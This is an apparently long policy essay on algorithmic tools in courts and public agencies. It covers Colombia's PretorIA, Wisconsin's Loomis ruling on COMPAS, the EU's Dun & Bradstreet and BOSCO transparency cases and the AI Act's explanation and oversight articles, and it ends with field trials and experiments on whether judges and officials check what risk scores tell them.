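The public heard that the tool worked long before it did. In February 2019 the Universidad del Rosario invited people to see the first artificial intelligence system for justice at the Constitutional Court, when the Court had only a short trial. Sierra Cadena claimed the trial had improved the handling of health tutelas by 900%. GISWatch found that the figure apparently measured how fast the software created documents and left out case selection, the task the Court needed help with. At a debate that March, the promoters did not answer technical questions about the data or possible bias.

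The Buenos Aires laboratory also advertised that Prometea had suggested 32 priority cases out of 2,016 rulings in under two minutes, a job that would have taken a person 96 working days. This does not show whether Prometea suggested the right cases. The laboratory later repeated the claim about PretorIA on its website, although PretorIA does not suggest cases.

The mistake persists. University of Oxford's *Colombia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system, correctly describes PretorIA as a search engine that works beside manual selection, but on the same page it credits Prometea with flagging urgent tutelas at the Constitutional Court and cutting 96 days to two minutes. In *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), from the partner university, Universidad del Rosario, the law dean says PretorIA makes the selection according to the judge's criteria,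 though he adds that it does not replace the judge's decision. A litigant who wanted to know whether software had rejected their case would find contradictory answers from respectable sources.

Publishing the code would settle much of this. The Court said in 2020 that PretorIA was open source and that it would release the code and manuals once the system was ready, but it does not appear to have done so. The Court has been stricter with others. It held that the authorities violated a person's right to public information by refusing to disclose the source code of a public health app, and it examined a judge's use of ChatGPT in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024).

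### PretorIA in 2026

PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day, according to the University of Oxford, while people still review each file individually. Ramos explained in 2024 that each justice's office searches with its own criteria, and that the software does not select, preselect or suggest anything. It is meant to catch errors in the manual preselection and reveal patterns, such as a rise in complaints against one agency. She argued for keeping people in charge because a case can look repetitive but differ in one small fact that matters. She also said that software that works from patterns would never identify the case of Chucho, a bear whose lawyer had sought habeas corpus for him, as one that deserved the Court's attention.

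If the Court's staff read a file before seeing what PretorIA found, their reading is an independent check, and the search can catch what they missed. This order avoids a weakness of the Dutch software, which showed the score first.

But a second check adds work. The Court wanted the tool because it could not keep up, and the original hope was that organised information would let people decide faster. In early 2020 the Court's president expected to rule on "many, many more tutelas". In 2022 the Court selected 407 out of 633,463. In July 2026 the Universidad del Rosario put arrivals at up to 5,000 a day, and Semana's *La IA contra la congestión judicial* (2026) counted more than 1.2 million tutelas in Colombian courts over the past year. Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026) reported that Paola Meneses, the current president, gave a figure of 5,600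 a day in August and expected the backlog to last until 2028. These figures don't prove that PretorIA failed, since the number of tutelas has roughly doubled since 2019 and nine justices can only write so many rulings, but the relief that its promoters promised has not come.

The volume also strains the manual reading. If a person needs 96 working days to read 2,016 rulings, as the publicity claimed, they read 21 a day, and 5,000 arrivals a day would occupy about 240 full-time readers. The whole Court had 379 staff in 2018. Either people read much faster than the promoters assumed or each file gets only a brief look. As files accumulate, staff may start opening only those that a search returns, and the labels would then determine in practice which cases anybody considers.

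Nobody appears to have published an evaluation that could show whether this is happening. Karisma and El Veinte (2024), two Colombian rights organisations, told the Court that there was no evidence on whether the digital tools used across the judicial system were suitable. Saavedra and Upegui had suggested simple ways to measure PretorIA's speed and accuracy, such as timing the law students' summaries with and without it and comparing its labels with human ones. But to learn whether the Court now finds important cases it used to miss, experienced lawyers would have to read a random sample of rejected files in full, perhaps 1,000 a year, and count the ones that deserved review.

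### Rebuilding compared with installing

The Court's process fits the prediction about adaptation well. The Court tried the foreign tool, compared it with others, found that a predictive function was wrong for its procedure, and trained its own staff before launch. Colombia's nineteenth-century borrowing was far less careful, so one institution's choices can differ from a country's general record.

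The prediction, however, was that adapted tools correct more wrong decisions, and it is not known how many PretorIA has corrected. It avoided new harm partly because its design gave the software so little to do. A probation service cannot easily copy this approach, because it wants an estimate of risk, and a tool without prediction could not provide one. The Court could drop prediction because its justices never needed a forecast to choose cases. It also had a free system, a willing foreign laboratory and staff who knew the subject better than any supplier.

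Whether PretorIA counts as a transferred tool is also debatable. Saavedra and Upegui call it the Court's own system and not strictly an adaptation, since it shares little with Prometea beyond the developers and the original idea. On that view, the case supports building tools at home with foreign help and provides less evidence about importing them. But if every heavily changed tool counts as a new one, only the lightly changed ones remain to test whether adaptation helps.

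A proper comparison would need a similar court that had installed Prometea unchanged for the same job, with both courts counting the cases they missed. Two pilots for the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, don't provide this comparison because the same team built them and they dealt with different work, trademarks and election disputes.

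## Can the affected person learn how the result was reached?

Staff at Colombia's Constitutional Court can trace most of PretorIA's labels to a rule that a colleague wrote, but litigants see neither the rule nor the label. In other countries, people have gone to court to find out how a tool reached its result. The tools' owners usually object that the method is a trade secret or that publishing it would help hackers, and courts have ruled very differently on these objections.

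### What a useful explanation contains

An explanation is useful if the person can act on it. To do that, they need to know which facts about them the tool used, how much each fact counted, what would have changed the result, and how often results like theirs are wrong.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and, when she asks why, sends her its scoring formula, 62 − 9a − 4b + 3c. Here a is the number of late payments in the past two years, b the number of times she has moved in the past five, and c the number of years she has worked for her present employer. She has paid everything on time, moved twice and had the same job for three years, so she calculates a score of 62 − 0 − 8 + 9 = 63. She still can't tell why she was refused, because the lender hasn't told her that it accepts anybody who scores 55 or more, or that its file shows one late payment, which belongs to another woman with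 the same name and lowers her score to 54.

A copy of the three inputs would have shown her the mistake in a minute, without any formula. With the weights, she would also have seen that the late payment took nine points off her score and therefore decided the result.

An explanation of what would have changed the result is the easiest for her to understand, but several are true and the lender can choose which to give. She would have passed with no late payment (63), one fewer house move (58) or one more year in her job (57). If the lender mentioned only the job, its explanation would be true, but she would wait a year with the mistake still in her file.

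The error rate matters most when the inputs are all correct. If 80 of every 100 people who score 54 would repay, refusing an applicant with that score is usually wrong, so she can ask a reviewer to look at her savings or rent record. Lenders often don't know this figure, because the people they refuse never get the chance to repay. Courts have the same difficulty with people they keep in prison.

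Because the formulas in the Dutch OxRec program were swapped, even a perfect explanation of the published formula would not have shown a defendant how the program calculated his score.

### Wisconsin: warnings instead of weights

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation.

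Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the information while Northpointe kept its weights secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin denied his request in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He had received the scores as bar charts and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, such as that the police had arrested him 12 times. The court reasoned that he could check those answers and that the judge had seen the same copy. Of the four pieces of information, Loomis had only the inputs. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know which population the tool had compared him with.

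The court did restrict the use of the scores. They may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must carry written warnings with this content:

- Northpointe has invoked its ownership of the method to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
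- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
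- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings tell a judge to be careful but not how careful. The court had some figures it could have used. Its opinion cites a Californian study in which the general reoffending scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, and the violence scale did not. It also cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Florida that found different kinds of error for black and white people. The required text contains no number and does not say that the violence scale had done worse. (Whether such warnings change what judges do is a matter for the next section, which covers an experiment on them.)

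Loomis's sentence stayed the same. The judge later said it would have been identical without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer conceded he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned the tool. Still, a judge's later assurance is weak evidence, and this one fits poorly with what the judge told Loomis at the original hearing, that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community.

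Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused.

### Austria: the procedure "actually applied"

The same objection had a different outcome in Europe. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. She complained to the data-protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, to which Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her.

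The company had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, which could not explain why the operator had turned her down. The company refused to tell her more, citing a trade secret, and lost in court in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's order, decided that the company had done enough, although it had added nothing since losing. CK sued again.

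The Viennese court appointed an expert to list what the affected person needed. The list contained her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to produce scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the person profiled, had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The company also had to explain why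 the real profile differed from the one it had given CK.

The words "actually applied" are the most valuable part of the ruling, because a company can't satisfy them by describing a formula that its program does not follow. The suggestion about changed data is less reliable, since the company picks which change to mention, as in the example of the woman with one late payment. CK can partly protect herself by asking for a copy of her data, which the same article guarantees. She still gets no error rate, and nobody has to give her the weights themselves. The expert's list would have helped her more in a dispute, if she could afford someone to interpret it. A company could give the person a short explanation and their expert a full one, but the ruling requires only the short one.

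The Court of Justice held that a company that wants to withhold information it considers protected must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling sent CK's case back to Vienna more than five years after she had won an enforceable order, and it did not give her a phone contract. Courts in countries that copied the GDPR's wording, such as Brazil, may follow the European interpretation when weighing a trade secret, but they don't have to.

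### Spain: the code itself

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the result is that the person meets the conditions, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The program gives no reasons when the applicant does not meet them. By 2019, about 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people who might have qualified received the discount, according to *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) by Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies. Civio blamed complicated procedures as well as faulty software, so the gap does not measure how many people the program wrongly refused.

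In 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry in February 2019 to release everything except the code. Civio reported errors in the program that same year, according to its case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It later told the courts that BOSCO had refused widows and had required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention, faults it had found without seeing the code.

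Two courts refused to release the code in 2021 and 2024. They accepted a ministry official's warning that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws, reach data on disability or gender violence, get into tax and social security records, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Spain's Supreme Court reversed them on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. It accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO, but reasoned that copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their costs in a market. The state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing with anybody. The ministry could limit any remaining harm by making Civio promise not to distribute the code or use it for other purposes.

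The judges rejected the security argument because publishing source code makes flaws more dangerous in any program, so if that were enough to refuse, nobody could obtain public code. The lower courts had not weighed the risk against the benefit. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also find flaws early, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

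The judges held that the ministry's description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code shows exactly whether the program follows the law. They gave weight to the fact that Spain had no independent authority checking such programs, and that an error in an automatic system recurs in every similar case.

This reasoning works especially well for fixed rules. BOSCO is supposed to translate a regulation into computer instructions, so a reader can compare its code with the regulation. No regulation specifies how much weight drug misuse should have in a risk score, so a reader can compare OxRec's code only with the published formula. A language model's code would reveal very little, because what the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

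Civio won the case, but wrote in its report on 2025 that it still had not received the code at the end of the year and planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. It had also counted 1,266 rulings in favour of transparency that Spanish public bodies had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025. In August, Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests, including to social security and employment services, and looking for two or three cases to take to court. The Spanish right is therefore strong on paper, and Civio is determined to use it, but its effect is still unclear. No refused household was a party to the case, and the judgment did not reopen any refusal.

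### Sabah: an objection to the tool as such

In February 2020 a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, used software to help sentence a man for possessing a small amount of drugs. A company owned by the state of Sarawak built the tool, which recommends sentences based on patterns in both states' past cases. The man's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that Malaysian criminal procedure did not provide for such advice and that using it was unconstitutional. The magistrate went ahead. Ismail later told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that his client should have received a lighter sentence.

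Ismail wanted to be sentenced without the tool, so his objection did not require the court to decide what he was entitled to know about it. He does not appear to have received the weights or the cases behind the recommendation. The cases would probably have been the most useful explanation for a defence lawyer, since defence lawyers routinely argue that an earlier case was different. Malaysia's 2010 personal data law does not bind the federal and state governments, so it gave him no obvious way to make a request like CK's.

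### Who may look at the secret

| | What the person wanted | What they received | Who may see the method | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2016 | A new sentencing hearing | Scores and 21 answers | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Austria, 2025 | The logic behind a credit refusal | A right to an intelligible explanation | An authority or court, which decides what to pass on | None from the ruling itself |
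| Spain, 2025 | BOSCO's source code | Specification and tests, then an order for the code | The organisation that asked, perhaps under conditions | No individual decision at stake |
| Sabah, 2020 | A sentence without the tool | Apparently nothing about the method | The court did not need to decide | None |

The Austrian answer is probably the easiest for other legal systems to adopt, because it lets a company keep a real secret from its competitors without keeping it from everybody. But it needs a regulator or judge who can tell whether an explanation is true. Vienna's city administration accepted one that contradicted the facts, and the case moved forward only after a court appointed an expert. A country that copied the rule without anyone able to do the expert's job would leave the affected person in about the same position as Loomis. The Spanish answer depends less on the state and more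 on civil society, since few people refused a discount on their electricity could read the code themselves.

Courts can also forbid a tool that nobody can explain. Privacy Laws & Business (2025), a journal for data-protection lawyers, describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the screening of air passengers. The judges held that the law required criteria fixed in advance, which excluded self-learning systems. They reasoned partly that nobody could understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would undermine the right to a remedy. The ruling covers only passenger data, but its reasoning would apply just as well to a secret or unreadable score in a criminal court.

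Polish courts use a program to assign judges to cases. A judge there asked the Court of Justice whether a court can count as independent and impartial if nobody can inspect the program's code or verify how it works.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. It covers most of the high-risk AI systems the Act lists, when the deployer (the organisation using the system) bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

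Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of the gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves when an official confirms an automated result. A loan officer who refuses somebody after reading an AI score owes an explanation under Article 86 even if she considered the case carefully. The explanation covers the system's role and the decision as a whole, but the article does not mention weights or error rates. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

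The article could fall short for the Dutch defendant for a reason similar to the one in SCHUFA, where one organisation produced the score and another issued the refusal. The probation service uses OxRec, but the judge decides the sentence. If only the probation service counts as the deployer, the sentence is not the deployer's decision. The defendant could still ask for an explanation of the probation advice, if a court accepts that the advice is itself a decision that significantly affects him. He would get no explanation of STATIC-99R under the article, because the Dutch inspectors placed that tool outside the Act.

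For practical purposes, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now starts on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to that date. They did not postpone Article 86 itself, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, and until that rule applies, a deployer can answer that it has no high-risk system to explain. People assessed with an older tool used by a public authority may have to wait longer, because the Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such tools comply.

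Courts may widen or narrow Article 86. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a dispute over automatically generated phone bills, a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the article entitles customers to a clear explanation of the billing algorithm and whether judges may demand the source code from the company, as Privacy Laws & Business reports. Phone billing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the customer's claim under Article 86 looks weak. The question about judges' powers matters more, because a yes would let courts across the EU use something like the Spanish remedy against private companies.

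### Registers for everybody

Loomis, CK and Ismail all knew that a tool had played a part. Civio knew too, because a 2017 ministerial order requires electricity companies to use BOSCO. People without such a document have to find out another way. Public algorithm registers are meant to help them by listing and describing the tools that government bodies use.

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. Each agency writes its own entries, which typically describe a tool's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and how people are involved. Agencies have had no general legal duty to register their tools, and the share of tools covered is unknown because there is no full list of government software to compare the register with. Even a heavily used tool can be missing, as OxRec was before its late entry.

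Latin America's best-known lists of public-sector algorithms mostly come from universities. In Chile, GobLab, a research group at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, maintains a public repository of algorithms used by the state. In 2023, researchers at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes published a map of 113 automated systems in the public sector. Outsiders have no reason to flatter the tools and can list ones that an agency would prefer not to mention. But they depend on press reports, contracts and answers to information requests, so they are likely to miss tools that leave no public trace, and their descriptions go out of date when an agency changes its software without announcing it. Brazil is a partial exception, because the council that oversees its courts collects information on the courts' own AI projects.

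A register entry shows that a tool exists, which can be enough for someone to request more information. A particular person cannot learn from the entry which facts the tool used about them or what would have changed their result. Nobody appears to have won a challenge to an individual decision by relying on an entry in the Dutch register or any of the Latin American ones. Such a case would be hard to detect, because a lawyer who first learned of a tool from a register might cite only the documents obtained afterwards.

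Civio is campaigning for a compulsory national register in Spain. An entry would be more useful in court if it listed the software version in use and the date and results, broken down by group, of the tool's last accuracy check. A defendant could then show a judge an official error rate without obtaining the formula, and the agency could not easily dispute its own published figure.

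## Do judges and officials check what the tool tells them?

Lawmakers and courts rely heavily on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, in *Malenchik* (2010) and *Loomis*, accepted risk scores at sentencing because judges stay free to decide how much weight to give them. That reasoning holds only if judges use that freedom well. A reviewer can fail by following wrong advice (automation bias) or by overriding good advice.

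An override rate alone can't show whether officials check what a tool tells them. Suppose an official agrees with a tool in 95 of 100 cases. She may be copying it, or she may have reached the same answer on her own in 94 of them. To find out, somebody has to compare her decisions with and without the tool and check which were right.

### A bail court in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, hosted the first field trial that did this with real bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score, from one to six, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula, based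 on the county's own policies, turns the scores into a recommendation that the commissioner may ignore.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the design. Staff calculated the score for every eligible case but printed it only when the case number ended in an even digit. Only one clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analyses cover 1,891 cases from its first year. The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

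| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Allowed a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure is how often decisions matched the recommendation when nobody in the courtroom had seen it. Showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 948 cases. Chance alone would produce about 57% agreement if the commissioner and the tool each chose cash bail at random at their usual rates.

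It is harder to know whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this with the random assignment, which gives the two groups about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the commissioner released more of those people in one group, fewer of them must have faced cash bail there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in wrongly imposed bail from the releases they observe.

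The difference was small in the counts published by Imai and colleagues. In each group, 705 people received a signature bond. Of these, 211 were accused of a new offence while awaiting trial in the group without the score, and 202 in the group with it. Wrong releases therefore made up 22.4% of all cases without the score and 21.3% with it. Correct releases made up 52.4% and 53.1%, so wrongly imposed bail fell by 0.7 points. Overall, the commissioner made about 1.7 points fewer errors with the score, a difference chance could easily produce. The same calculation for missed court dates gives 0.8 points more errors with the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change for any outcome, and seeing the recommendations did not make the commissioner better at choosing which ones to override.

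The tool alone would have done worse than the commissioner, mainly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. In the cases where the commissioner saw the score, the tool recommended cash bail for 335 people and the commissioner imposed it on 243. Human review in Dane County therefore did correct errors, compared with letting the software decide alone, but the score added little to the commissioner's own judgment.

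*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the full trial, the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of five for new crime, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when the commissioner could not. But the share of people accused of a new crime did not change significantly (28% with the score and 27% without it), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

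The researchers offer two possible explanations. The score may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, although its developers designed it to work anywhere in the United States. Bail may also have made little difference, since the researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have prevented little, and the trial is a better test of whether officials follow advice than of whether good advice helps.

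### What the commissioner had besides the score

The commissioner did not depend on the printout. For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) observed hearings that each took three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people in a session. The commissioner looked at the charges and a police officer's sworn account, and heard a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defence lawyer often mentioned that the defendant had a job or family nearby, which the score leaves out.

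The score seems to have mattered most when the rest of the file left room for doubt. Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one of them over a violent attack on his fiancée. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured a signature bond. If he had refused the bond to a man who would have behaved, nobody would have learned that the refusal was a mistake.

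Judges who reviewed bail later in the same cases could also see the printout, but few looked at it. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, paid little attention to the violence flag because he did not know how the formula produced it. His reaction was sensible, and it shows that a reviewer who does not know how a warning was produced may ignore it as easily as follow it.

### Virginia, Kentucky and the quality of overrides

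In July 2002, Virginia gave its judges a risk score to help them identify low-risk people convicted of felonies (serious crimes) who could stay out of prison, as *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but used the scores less over time, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The public-safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

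Judges in Virginia also systematically departed from the score by being lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk largely because young people reoffend more. If the judges had followed the score, young people would have received longer sentences. A judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment for the same crime even if he is more likely to commit another, and a risk score cannot account for that. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats this as a limit of prediction at sentencing, where judges pursue several aims at once.

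The same freedom hurt other defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, a bail tool widened the racial gap in releases because judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to increase releases overall, but it did not. An official who counted overrides in Kentucky would have seen that judges were actively reviewing the recommendations, but could have missed that their review was making the outcome less fair.

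Experiments with lay people suggest the same. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ben Green and Yiling Chen found participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white one as low risk. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" in their work on public officials and algorithmic advice. Selective adherence is a harder problem than plain automation bias, because a person who rejects some advice and accepts the rest appears to be thinking independently.

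Some judges override algorithms well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm and found that a subset of them beat it. The researchers went through the case reports to collect facts the algorithm had not used. The successful judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about whether somebody will misbehave before trial. With only 62 judges the evidence is suggestive, but it suggests that any office with human reviewers could usefully check whether those reviewers have relevant information that the tool lacks.

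There is also a serious argument that judges should override tools less often. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose study the same review describes, built a more powerful algorithm and found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as people with a 48% risk. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But the PSA in Dane County did worse than the commissioner, so whether human review improves on a tool depends partly on the tool.

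The broadest but weakest evidence comes from Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, who combined 22 studies of courts and agencies that adopted risk tools and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If 40% of defendants went to jail before the tool, about 30% would afterwards. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the overall evidence as low in strength. Many such studies compare a court before and after adoption, when other things also change. Around the time Dane County adopted the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing and started sending text reminders of court dates. Without a randomised trial, some of the effect of the reminders could have been mistaken for an effect of the score.

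### Warnings, and who speaks first

In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a list of written warnings to guard against over-reliance. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged fifty real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

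The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail, according to a summary from Max Planck Law. Participants also got no better at spotting people who went on to reoffend. Using plain language or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were made no difference. When the researchers combined feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth.

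A general warning doesn't help a reader tell good advice from bad in a particular case, so it can only make people trust the tool less in every case. Judges have more training than jurors and might do better. The warnings are easy for other courts to copy, but the one direct test found no improvement in decisions.

Another possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this on 150 Spaniards, who used witness statements that clearly pointed one way to judge whether defendants were guilty. A fictional AI system also gave a verdict, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants saw the system's verdict before judging, and the other half judged first.

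In the case where the system was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its verdict got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first. The first group then saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or change their answer, and only 43% ended up right. The figure for the other group at that step was 34%, too close to tell the two apart. Of the 150 participants, only 25 accepted the wrong verdict outright, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium", so the advice mostly moved people toward the middle rating.

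A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the system suggested guilt, participants who judged before seeing the system's advice rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who saw the advice first rated it at 28. After everyone had seen the wrong advice, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right, so judging first did not reduce the number of people who accepted a wrong verdict.

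The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, so the effect may be a different size in court. But having officials judge before they see the tool's output would also leave a record of their own view, which the Dutch reports with OxRec scores lack, and a defendant's lawyer could ask why that view changed. Agudo and colleagues go further, proposing that a person decide, the software give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. Few offices with a backlog could do this for every case, though they might for the most serious ones.

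### What Article 14 asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to write human review into law. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 14 is better than a warning because it covers both the power and the knowledge to disagree, while Dutch officers who used OxRec had the power but not the knowledge. But every item in the article concerns what a reviewer is able to do. An agency could train its staff and give them a working override button, and so meet every requirement, while they still approved nearly everything. The article does not require agencies to measure how often reviewers depart from a system's output, or whether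 they are right to do so. The experiments on warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias will have little effect without such checks.

### Prisons in Catalonia

Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, according to a 2021 report by Gemma Saura and Laura Aragó that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated high risk reoffended. Officials do not see that figure when they use the tool and probably do not know it.

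The comparison with Wisconsin looks stark, but the missing column in this table matters more than the difference between the rows.

| | Agreed with the tool | Agreed without seeing the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bail commissioner, Dane County | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Dutch probation officers, OxRec | 78% | Unknown |
| Catalan prison officials, RisCanvi | 96.8% | Unknown |

Without the last column, nobody can say how much of the 96.8% is automation bias. Officials might agree because most prisoners are easy to classify. They could also reasonably keep a high rating for a group with an 18% reoffending rate if the rate among all prisoners were 6%, since that group would be three times as risky as average. Refusing prison leave to the whole group would be much harder to defend. Interpreting how often Spanish police keep the ratings from VioGén, which assesses the danger to women who report a violent partner,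 requires the same comparison.

The design of RisCanvi still gives good reason to suspect that officials agree with it too easily. The screen shows the tool's rating and asks the official to confirm or modify it. A different person has to validate any change, but an official who agrees can move on to the next prisoner. The rule probably exists to stop careless or corrupt changes, but it makes agreement the easiest choice when an official is in doubt.

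For one use, the AI Act does the opposite and puts the extra work on those who agree with the system. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. An agency could apply the same idea to a risk score by asking for a second signature only when a "high" rating would deprive a person of their liberty.

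### Workload, blame and job security

In Dane County, a commissioner who had three to seven minutes per person overrode almost half of the tool's recommendations to impose bail. This is hard to square with the explanation, often given by people who expect automation bias, that workload causes it. Perhaps the commissioner relied less on the tool because bail hearings were already short before it arrived, and he or she was used to deciding without a score. Officials who join after the tool is introduced may never form that habit. If so, reliance would grow as older staff retire, and a trial in the first year would not detect it.

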